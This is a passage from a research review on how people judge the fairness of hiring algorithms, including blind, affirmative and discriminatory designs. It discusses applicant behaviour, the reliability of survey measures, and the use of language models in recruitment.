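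Biased error rates lowered the algorithm's fairness rating by about 1.1 points when an outside company had built it, but by only about 0.1 points when the organisation's own computer scientists had. These figures are for an algorithm that follows hand-written rules and decides alone, in an organisation that publishes nothing about it. Publishing details of the algorithm made the drop caused by bias about half a point larger. Perhaps people are less forgiving of an organisation that has examined its algorithm closely enough to publish benchmarks and still uses it.

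Later studies find that applicants' results affect their judgments, but differ on how much. In Lavanchy and colleagues' second study, a good result roughly made up for having an algorithm decide, though participants only imagined applying.

### Choosing the algorithm and being hired by it

In *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, Estornell, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied people on both sides of a hiring decision. On Mechanical Turk, 114 "selectors" each compared two of three algorithms for hiring people to label dog photographs by breed, and recommended one. Another 1,404 people were the workers.

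| Algorithm | Information it uses | Accuracy (small gaps) | Accuracy (large gaps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score on a labelling test | 88.4% | 73.0% |
| 2 | Test score, eyesight, age | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| 3 | Test score, eyesight, age, parents' occupation and income | 94.7% | 94.7% |

The workers labelled ten photographs for 50 cents and then learned whether the algorithm had hired them to label three more for another 50 cents. Again, the researchers had invented the algorithms and hired people at random. Workers rated from 1 to 5 how fair the procedure was, how justified the decision was and how satisfied they were. They also received a $1 bonus and could give some of it to the selector who had supposedly recommended the algorithm.

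Selectors mostly recommended the more accurate algorithm. They judged algorithm 3 fairer than the other two, even though it used parents' income to decide who should label dogs. Reminding them that fairness was important made no detectable difference.

Hired workers rated the process higher than rejected workers did on all three questions, as Wang and colleagues would expect. But almost exactly the same proportion of each group shared the bonus with the person behind the process.

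Among rejected workers who had not seen the accuracy figures, ratings of the three algorithms were nearly the same, but fewer workers shared the bonus if algorithm 3 had rejected them. People may have resented losing work because of their parents' jobs, even if their ratings didn't show it. When the figures were visible, algorithm 1, the least accurate, did worst. These comparisons are fragile because only 928 workers saw the final wording of the bonus question, which leaves about 50 rejected workers for each algorithm at each level of accuracy information. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance.

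Some workers cared more about the information used than about being hired. Those who reported poor eyesight gave ratings about one point lower than everyone else, a larger gap than between rejected and hired workers. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' ranking, but people with poor eyesight may also have found the photographs harder to label and enjoyed the task less. Workers with low-income parents, who might also have felt disadvantaged, gave about the same ratings as everyone else.

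Estornell and colleagues left out race and gender to avoid legal complications, so their experiment can't show how people react when an algorithm uses either. In a pilot survey of 50 people, judgements of whether it was fair to use a piece of information closely followed how relevant respondents thought it was to the job, and had almost nothing to do with whether people can control it. If the same is true of race, people object to Dana's extra points more because they think race is irrelevant to the job than because nobody chooses their race. That would fit Nyarko and colleagues' finding that opposition to a race-aware bail tool fell when people read that using race would correct its mistakes.

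People choosing a hiring algorithm consider gender as well as accuracy. In *Gender Representation and the Adoption of Hiring Algorithms*, MBA students and executives were half as likely to recommend an algorithm that reduced the number of women hired as one that left it unchanged or increased it, even after accounting for the algorithm's effect on job performance. Fear of breaking the law did not explain this, and the study found no similar effect for age or country of origin. Because the comparison combines algorithms that hired more women with those that made no difference, it doesn't show whether participants welcomed an increase or only objected to a decrease.

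### Do workers see discrimination in an algorithm's decision?

The economist Hannah Ruebeck registered two experiments in which online workers miss out on better-paid work. In the first, *Reducing perceptions of discrimination* (2022), workers on Prolific took quizzes and competed for a harder, higher-paid proofreading job. They were judged by a manager who knew their race and gender, a manager who did not, or an algorithm that used only quiz scores and education. Half of the workers judged by the algorithm saw the race and gender of people it had promoted before, who were nearly all white men.

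Workers who didn't get the harder job explained in their own words what about their profile would have had to be different for them to get it. Ruebeck counted any mention of race, gender, bias or discrimination as perceived discrimination. Workers then proofread between six and eighteen paragraphs at the lower rate, as a measure of effort, and stated the lowest pay they would accept to do the work again.

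The registry lists no paper or data for this experiment, but the plan for its successor, *Reducing perceptions of discrimination (follow-up to AEARCTR-0009592)* (2023), gives some of the results. Among women and men from racial minorities, about 40% perceived discrimination when the manager knew their race and gender, compared with about 20% for the algorithm. In the RAND experiment, by contrast, people were about equally likely to suspect an algorithm and human professionals of bias. Ruebeck's workers had a reason to trust the algorithm more, because they knew it did not use demographic information. They also had to bring up discrimination unprompted.

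It is unclear why a fifth of workers still saw discrimination in an algorithm that didn't know their race or gender. They may have misunderstood how it worked, or realised that a blind algorithm can still discriminate. The follow-up, which recruited workers in autumn 2023, was meant to tell these explanations apart by paying workers for correct answers about how the method worked. It also moved the experiment from promotion to hiring and added an algorithm that lets the link between quiz scores and performance differ by race and gender, much like the separate lines in Ho and Xiang's example of computer science electives. Ruebeck points out in the plan that this can make an algorithm less biased, although workers may think it does the opposite.

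The follow-up has six groups of about 530 workers, which differ in who or what makes the hiring decision and whether workers see whom that method hired before. Rejected workers state the lowest pay, from 10 cents to $1 a paragraph, at which they would want the same method to consider them again. They do the same for a simple rule that hires the people with the highest quiz scores. If someone wants 60 cents to be considered by the algorithm again but 40 cents under the simple rule, the difference of about 20 cents a paragraph measures their aversion to the algorithm. This would express any loss of fairness in money, which a rating can't do. The follow-up's registry entry lists no paper or data either.

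### Do people still apply?

In a Pew survey, two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply for a job where AI helps make hiring decisions. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) gave people a reason to apply, and very few stayed away. Participants wrote an application and then decided whether to enter it in a competition, where success paid well and staying out paid a safe amount. They chose separately for four kinds of evaluation: by a person, by ChatGPT, by a person with ChatGPT's advice, and by ChatGPT with a person's advice.

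When ChatGPT alone evaluated applications, the share of women who applied was 4.6 percentage points lower than with a human evaluator, and the share of men was 3.2 points lower. These drops are small compared with the fall in fairness ratings that Lavanchy and colleagues found when an algorithm replaced the manager. People evidently apply through processes they dislike if their chances seem good enough. The experiment may understate how many people an algorithm would deter in real life, because participants had already written their applications and submitting them took no further work.

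Behaviour did match the fairness ratings in one respect. Involving a person only partly restored the ratings, and it did not remove people's reluctance.

The people who withdrew were mainly those who had avoided competition in an earlier task. ChatGPT gave the women in this group the strongest evaluations of anyone, but they underestimated their chances and applied least often. A company that measured only the average drop in applications would miss that it was losing some of its best candidates.

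*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Debiasing on Applicant Quality* (Awad, Balafoutas and colleagues, 2023) found no such deterrent for women in particular. In two experiments with 1,002 people in the United States, replacing a human evaluator with AI did not change the quality of the applicants or the balance of men and women.

In a real labour market, AI assessment can attract women. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) reports two field experiments on recruitment in tech. In the first, according to ArtsHub's *Women believe AI reduces bias in recruitment process*, more than 700 applicants for a web designer job were told whether AI or a person would assess them. AI assessment narrowed the gap between men's and women's completion rates, and Irlenbusch and colleagues report that it can more than double the share of top applicants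 who are women. Survey answers suggested that women expected bias from human evaluators. ArtsHub adds that men feared AI would take away an advantage.

These results fit the idea that applicants weigh an evaluator's prejudice against its ability to recognise talent. Women applying for tech jobs have more reason to expect prejudice from a recruiter than participants in an online writing competition do. Irlenbusch and colleagues suggest that applicants also draw conclusions about the company from an announcement about AI, such as how transparent it is likely to be. The field experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

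How a company interviews applicants may matter more than who assesses them. In a field experiment with real applicants, Avery, Ip and colleagues (*A Brave New World of Hiring*, 2026) tested asynchronous interviews, in which people submit their answers online without meeting an interviewer. These interviews cut the number who continued with their application by more than 50%, and the effect was strongest for women. An employer that introduces AI assessment and asynchronous interviews together could easily lose more women through the interviews than it gains through the assessment.

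People may object to an algorithm even less once they have a job. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 382 people do repeated production tasks in the video game Minecraft under a human manager, an AI manager or a mix of both. The AI manager paid workers 40% less, yet they were no less motivated and did not feel less fairly treated. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that self-interest drives fairness ratings, since lower pay is clearly an unfavourable outcome. Workers may have had no obvious standard for what the task should pay, whereas job applicants know that passing is better than failing.

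### The fairest algorithm and the most attractive one

The jobseekers in Morse and colleagues' study rated blind algorithms the fairest but were not significantly more willing to apply. In *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2026) found that people do act on this preference when money is involved. Workers did two tasks and a job task that combined both, then chose whether a manager or an algorithm should decide between them and another worker. They chose the algorithm more often when they knew it did not use gender to predict performance. Explaining how the algorithm works made no difference.

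Managers also chose whether to hand the decision to the algorithm, and overconfidence made them reluctant to do so. They became more willing after receiving feedback on how well they had picked the best workers themselves.

Blind hiring can also attract applicants when a person does the hiring. Boring, Coffman and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated labour market for a coding task and found that women applied more often when their résumé hid their gender and age, while men's behaviour did not change. Irlenbusch and colleagues, however, found that hiding gender had no effect on applications under any kind of evaluation. The results may differ because a coding task brings to mind a stereotype about women's ability, which a general written application may not do.

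*Inclusive AI in hiring* (Ip, 2025) shows the clearest gap between how people rate algorithms and how they behave. In mock labour markets, people decided whether to apply for a competitive job under different hiring algorithms. They thought a gender-blind algorithm was the fairest, but an algorithm that ensured men and women had equal chances of success attracted the most female applicants.

Both can be true of the same person. Suppose getting the job pays $10 and staying out pays $4, so applying is worthwhile on average only if the chance of getting the job is above 40%. A blind algorithm that rewards experience in a male-dominated industry gives Dana a 35% chance, and one that equalises the chances of men and women gives her 45%. Dana can sincerely call the blind algorithm fairer and apply only under the other one, because a fairness rating is a judgement of how the rules treat everybody,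 while her decision to apply depends mostly on what they do for her.

Awad and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Removing bias from the evaluation increased the gender diversity of applicants without reducing the number of good ones, whether the evaluators were human or AI. *The impact of AI and Debiasing on job applicants*, a registry entry for what appears to be the same project, describes the "debiased" humans as evaluators trained on equal opportunities for all genders. Women may therefore care more about whether someone has acted to reduce bias than about whether a person or a machine judges them.

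### Has anyone tested an openly affirmative algorithm?

There seems to be no behavioural experiment in which applicants are told explicitly that an algorithm favours historically marginalised groups. Ip's equal-chance algorithm comes closest. If men score higher on average on whatever the employer measures, equalising the chances of men and women means passing over some men for women with lower scores, as a points bonus for women would. But Ip presents the algorithm as a way to remove bias, and people may react differently to "equal chances for men and women" than to "more likely to recommend women", even when the same people get the job.

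Ruebeck's race- and gender-aware algorithm is also not quite an affirmative algorithm, because it is meant to predict performance, not to favour anyone. Workers who hear only that it uses race and gender could assume either that it helps them or that it harms them.

Existing experiments suggest that an openly affirmative algorithm would attract more applicants like Dana, including some who would rate it as less fair than equal treatment. They provide much less evidence about applicants like Paul. In Boring and colleagues' experiment, men applied just as often when the employer hid gender, but losing a possible advantage is milder than facing a stated disadvantage. Paul might stop applying, or he might apply anyway and complain if he is rejected.

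## How far can these ratings be trusted?

The order of the ratings is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. Only a very large error could put the discriminatory algorithm above the fair one. The affirmative algorithm's place between them is less certain, because it depends on how the researchers worded the descriptions and who answered, and because nobody compared the designs directly.

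### Are fairness, trust, objectivity and support separate attitudes?

Someone who dislikes hiring software may give it low marks on every question without thinking much about any of them. In *Lay Perceptions*, Lima and colleagues asked everyone to rate an algorithm that gave Black applicants lower scores. They found that people's ratings were strongly correlated, so a person's answer to one question helped predict their answers to the others.

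| Correlation | Distributive fairness | Procedural fairness | Interpersonal fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural fairness | 0.88 | | |
| Interpersonal fairness | 0.69 | 0.66 | |
| Trust | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

Distributive fairness ratings and trust have a correlation of 0.83, so differences in the fairness ratings account for about 69% of the variation in trust (0.83 squared is 0.69). If you guessed a participant's trust from their fairness rating, you would still typically be off by about 0.85 points on the seven-point scale.

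This kind of overlap makes it hard to say which attitude influences another, but overlapping ratings of an algorithm can still differ. If everyone who read the affirmative description rated their trust in the algorithm exactly one point higher than its fairness, the two ratings would correlate perfectly but always differ by a point.

Overlap between two ratings can even make a difference between them more credible. In the hiring experiment, the affirmative algorithm was 42% of the way from the discriminatory algorithm to the fair one on fairness, and 60% of the way on trust. The same people gave both ratings, so much of the chance variation from who read which version affects both and cancels out in the comparison. If the two ratings correlate at 0.83, the difference between 42% and 60% is, by a rough calculation, more than three times its standard error. The true correlation is probably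 lower, because this experiment used only one question each for fairness and trust, which makes the ratings noisier. At 0.5, the difference is still about twice its standard error, so it is probably real.

People also rate an algorithm differently on different questions when its description gives them a reason to. *What Do People Want From Algorithms?* (2025), an experiment on algorithms in government, found that the policy area had the most effect on ratings of fairness and acceptability, while accuracy had the most effect on ratings of efficiency. A similar experiment on hiring could tell some participants that the people an algorithm recommends usually do well in the job. If this raises ratings of trust much more than ratings of fairness, the two questions measure different things.

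### Does the fair description give away the answer?

Participants read that the algorithm was "treating members of all demographic groups equally" and then rated how fair it was. To many people "fair" means equal treatment, so a high rating partly repeats the text. This weakens Lima and colleagues' conclusion about how much people care about algorithmic fairness. Repetition probably doesn't fully explain the ratings, though. The description contains nothing about whether companies should use the algorithm, yet it raised support by 0.59 points compared with the control, almost as much as it raised fairness ratings (0.67).

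The comparison between the affirmative and discriminatory algorithms doesn't have this problem, because neither text mentions equality.

Instead of a verdict, researchers could give participants numbers, such as that out of 100 similarly qualified applicants from each group, the algorithm recommends 50 from each, or 60 from one and 40 from the other. The biased error rates that Wang and colleagues took from a real computer vision algorithm lowered perceived fairness by only 0.40 points. Recommendation numbers are easier to interpret than error rates, so they would probably have a larger effect, but perhaps not as large as an outright statement.

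The description of the fair algorithm also doesn't mention unequal results. Mourali and colleagues point out that equal treatment can produce them, and some people who rated the fair algorithm highly might have changed their minds if they had learned that it gives Dana's group half as many interviews as Paul's.

### Facts that applicants rarely have

Every version presents the algorithm's behaviour as an established finding, but a real applicant usually has only a rejection email or a promise from the company, which some applicants won't believe. If half believed the promise and rated the algorithm as readers of the fair version did, while the other half rated it as the control group did, the average rating would be about 0.33 points above the control group's instead of 0.67.

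Jobseekers in Morse and colleagues' experiment read such a promise from an employer. The algorithm that ignores race and gender scored about 0.3 standard deviations above the control, compared with 0.4 for the fair algorithm in the hiring experiment. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that doubt about the employer explains the smaller gap. A direct test would give everyone the same finding but attribute it to the company for some participants, to an outside auditor for others and to nobody for the rest. An auditor would be a realistic source, since New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms.

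Doubt of this kind should shrink all the gaps between the ratings without reversing the ratings' order. An employer that admits to favouring privileged groups may be an exception, because people have little reason to suspect a company of making that up.

### Which groups did people have in mind?

None of the descriptions names a group, but research that Lima and colleagues cite found that people accept affirmative action more readily for some groups, such as disabled people, than for others. In the hiring experiment, 79% of participants mentioned a racial or ethnic group as marginalised, while only 6% mentioned disabled people. The affirmative algorithm's rating therefore mostly reflects views of an algorithm that people assume favours racial minorities. One that favours disabled applicants might be rated considerably higher.

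Naming a group could also change what people count as fair. Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge loan decisions and tested whether learning the applicants' race or gender affected those judgments. People tended to prefer "calibrated" fairness, which considers how likely each applicant is to repay, and the researchers report some support for the principle of affirmative action. The result may not apply to Dana and Paul, because an interview can't be divided in proportion to merit as a loan can.

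To test whether the ratings depend on which groups are named, researchers could give the affirmative and discriminatory descriptions to several sets of participants, each with a different pair of groups: Black and white applicants, women and men, or disabled and non-disabled applicants. Algorithms that favor the privileged group would probably be rated low for every pair, but the 42% figure would probably vary.

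### Would people judge the designs differently side by side?

Each participant saw only one design, so the experiment doesn't show how many individuals prefer the fair algorithm to the affirmative one. A randomly chosen reader of the fair version gives a higher fairness rating than a randomly chosen reader of the affirmative version about 70% of the time. If people who are generous to one algorithm tend to be generous to the other, the share of individuals who would rate the fair one higher is larger than 70%. It would be about 77% if the two ratings correlated at 0.5, and 88% if they correlated at 0.8.

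A comparison could also change the ratings. Next to the discriminatory algorithm, the affirmative one might look like an attempt to put things right. But people who read both texts would notice that they have the same form, and some might feel obliged to condemn both algorithms or neither. It is hard to say which reaction would be more common.

Nobody seems to have randomly assigned people to judge the three hiring designs either alone or together, so the nearest evidence comes from studies that use one method or the other. In Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues' experiments, participants read about both of the company's options, and seeing the biased one may have made the other's loss of accuracy easier to accept. The 90% who preferred a race-blind bail tool in Nyarko and colleagues' survey were also choosing directly between two tools, which can produce a large majority from a mild preference.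 If everyone rated one tool just half a point higher than the other, 100% would choose it.

Asking people to compare a system with a human may also hide differences in how they rate systems. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) asked 397 people whether a system would do thirteen tasks better or worse than a human, and varied the word they used for the system. The word made no detectable difference. In a second experiment without that explicit comparison, the word did affect ratings of fairness and trust. The researchers suspect that people who compare a system with a human think of it only as "not a human" and pay less attention to what kind of system it is.

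The simplest test would be to have everyone rate one design, then show them the other two and let them rate all three. The initial ratings would replicate the original experiment, and the later ones would show how much comparing the designs changes people's minds.

### Who took part?

The participants, all US residents on Prolific, were mostly White and leaned slightly liberal. If the sample had averaged "moderate", ratings of the affirmative algorithm would have been closer to those of the discriminatory one on every measure, according to a rough estimate from the published results.

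| Position from discriminatory (0%) to fair (100%), hiring | Fairness | Trust | Objectivity | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sample | 42% | 60% | 44% | 54% |
| Sample with moderate average politics | 35% | 52% | 36% | 44% |

After the correction, the affirmative algorithm is still rated between the fair and discriminatory ones. The claim that liberals rate it as highly as the fair one does not hold in this sample, with or without the correction. Conservatives who take surveys on Prolific may also differ from those who don't, and the correction can't fix that. A random sample of the whole population would be a better check.

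Grouping participants as White or "Non-White" hides some differences. The researchers note that Black participants were relatively more critical of the discriminatory hiring algorithm. The survey also didn't offer "Hispanic" as a racial option, so some Hispanic participants probably ended up in the White group. In Kravitz and Klineberg's survey, Hispanic respondents' preferences were closer to those of Black respondents than to those of white respondents. If the same is true here, counting Hispanic participants as White makes the two groups look more alike than they are. That would help explain the weak racial differences in hiring, but it wouldn't undermine the clear difference in bail. A new study could ask about Hispanic origin separately and recruit a few hundred people from each group.

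### What can about 600 people show?

Lima and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an interaction with a partial eta squared of 0.04, so their experiment was less likely to detect a smaller one. With 598 people and a true value of 0.01, it would detect an interaction between the design and the information about past discrimination only about 40% of the time, and an interaction between the design and race about 50% of the time.

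Effects of that size are quite plausible, since the significant interactions with politics and race were only 0.02 or 0.03. The large differences between the designs can be trusted. The null results are in doubt: race may matter in hiring, politics may matter in bail, and information about past discrimination may have an effect. In hiring, the people who read that information were recruited late, which adds to the doubt about its effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.01, a study would need about 1,350 people for the information and 1,100 for race.

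The algorithm in *Lay Perceptions* was so plainly discriminatory that many ratings may already have been near the bottom of the scale. Lima and colleagues give this as a possible reason for the small effects. Ratings at the bottom can't fall further, so White participants, whose ratings fell after they read about past discrimination, may have changed their views more than the averages suggest. The researchers propose repeating the study with an algorithm whose bias is less obvious.

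### One coder and some pressure to look good

The researchers' explanation for the political divide relies on participants' own descriptions of marginalised groups, all of which one author sorted into categories. Some of the sorting required judgement. For example, 9% of people in the hiring experiment mentioned "minorities" or something similarly vague, which the author counted separately. Another coder might have counted many of those answers as references to race. If conservatives tend to use the vague term, counting them that way would shrink the apparent political difference in who mentions race.

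A second coder who knew nothing about the participants could sort a few hundred answers again. Raw agreement would be misleading, because two coders who both say "race" 80% of the time would agree on 68% of answers by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders agreed on 95% of answers, kappa would be (0.95 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.84, which most researchers would accept. The ratings of the algorithms don't depend on the coding, so a low kappa wouldn't affect them.

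The ratings may depend on what people are willing to admit. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have rated the discriminatory algorithm more harshly to look good. Some liberals might also have rated the affirmative one more favorably for the same reason. The surveys were online, which probably reduced this pressure, and the most conservative participants evidently felt free to rate the affirmative algorithm as low as the discriminatory one.

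A list experiment could estimate how much people hide their views. One group reads four harmless statements and reports only *how many* they agree with. Another group does the same with those four plus "I would support a hiring algorithm that favours historically privileged groups". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.1, about 10% agree with the extra statement, and no individual has revealed their answer to it. But the estimate would be imprecise. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points.

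### "Algorithm", "computer program" or "AI"?

Langer and colleagues, two of whom later worked on the hiring experiment, also tested whether a system's name affects its ratings. They took two of Lee's descriptions, one of an algorithm that assigns maintenance work in a factory and one of an algorithm that evaluates a call-centre employee. They then replaced "algorithm" with one of five other terms or with "a manager". Each of the 622 participants, mostly from the UK, read one description.

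Across the two tasks, people rated an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" as fairer than "artificial intelligence". They also trusted both, and a "robot", more than AI. Ratings for a "computer program" and AI did not detectably differ. The effect also depended on the task. The statistical model was rated best of all the systems for evaluating an employee and worst for assigning work. On a seven-statement measure of procedural justice, the terms made no detectable difference, possibly because the effects on individual statements cancelled out. If so, studies that measure fairness with one question, as the hiring experiment does, may be more sensitive to the term used.

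Langer and colleagues suggest that terminology may partly explain why some studies contradict each other. Lee's participants preferred a human manager to an "algorithm" in hiring, while participants in an admissions study by Marcinkowski and colleagues preferred an "AI technology" to a human. But in Langer and colleagues' own experiment, "AI" did worse than "algorithm", so differences between hiring and admissions seem a likelier explanation.

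Differences in wording make it hard to compare studies, such as a poll about "AI" and an experiment about an "algorithm". Wording is a smaller problem for comparisons within the hiring experiment, because every version used the same word. Using "AI" instead might lower the ratings of all four designs by, say, half a point and leave the gaps between them unchanged. It could also change the gaps, if people think of AI as having intentions and see its preference for one group as deliberate. An experiment that tested each of the four versions with two or three terms would settle this. The earlier research by Langer and colleagues can't, because it predates ChatGPT and "AI" may now bring something quite different to mind.

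### Would people in other countries agree?

There is little direct evidence. *Robots are judging me* (Hilliard, Guenole and Leutner, 2022) reviewed seven studies of recruitment tools with more than 1,300 participants. Two of the three authors worked for companies in the industry, Holistic AI and HireVue. In a Chinese study, people thought recorded video interviews were equally fair whether a human or an algorithm rated them. American participants considered human résumé screening fairer. French professionals accepted that algorithms are more objective but still preferred human judgement.

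These results could reflect national attitudes, but the tools and questions also differ. According to *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the field, Lee measured fairness in the United States with one question on a seven-point scale, while Binns and colleagues measured it in the UK with several statements on a five-point scale.

Views of the affirmative algorithm are probably the most likely to vary between countries. People might take "historically marginalized groups" to mean lower castes in India and immigrants in much of Europe, and laws on hiring preferences vary just as widely. To compare countries fairly, researchers should use the same three descriptions everywhere, first without naming groups and then with local examples. They should compare where the affirmative algorithm's rating falls between the other two, not its average rating. If people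 in one country avoid the ends of the scale, the gaps between ratings shrink in proportion, but this relative position stays the same.

### Does the description still fit in 2026?

An employer in 2026 can give a general-purpose language model written instructions about what to look for in an application, instead of using a scoring program trained on several companies' past decisions. The language model can still produce scores, but it learned mainly from a wide range of text rather than from those companies' recruiters, and it can explain its recommendation in ordinary language.

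This matters most for the control algorithm, because its rating depends on what people assume about software trained on past hiring decisions, and they may assume something different about a language model. The objectivity and trust ratings could change too. Applicants may worry less about being overlooked by a system that can identify a "numeric modeler" as a kind of statistician. A written reason might also help, as it did in Malin and colleagues' experiment.

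The affirmative design may change even more, because the employer no longer has to present its preference as an audit finding. With a language model, the employer could write a sentence telling it to choose the candidate from the marginalised group when two candidates are about equally qualified. This would make the employer's purpose much clearer, so supporters might like the design better and opponents might be angrier.

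The ratings should carry over best from one kind of software to another when they concern the hiring rule itself. Paul loses the interview to Dana with either kind, and someone who objects to that is unlikely to care how the software works. Researchers could test this by describing each of the four designs both as a scoring program trained on past decisions and as a language model that follows instructions. In the affirmative and discriminatory versions, they could also vary whether the preference was discovered in an audit or written by the employer.
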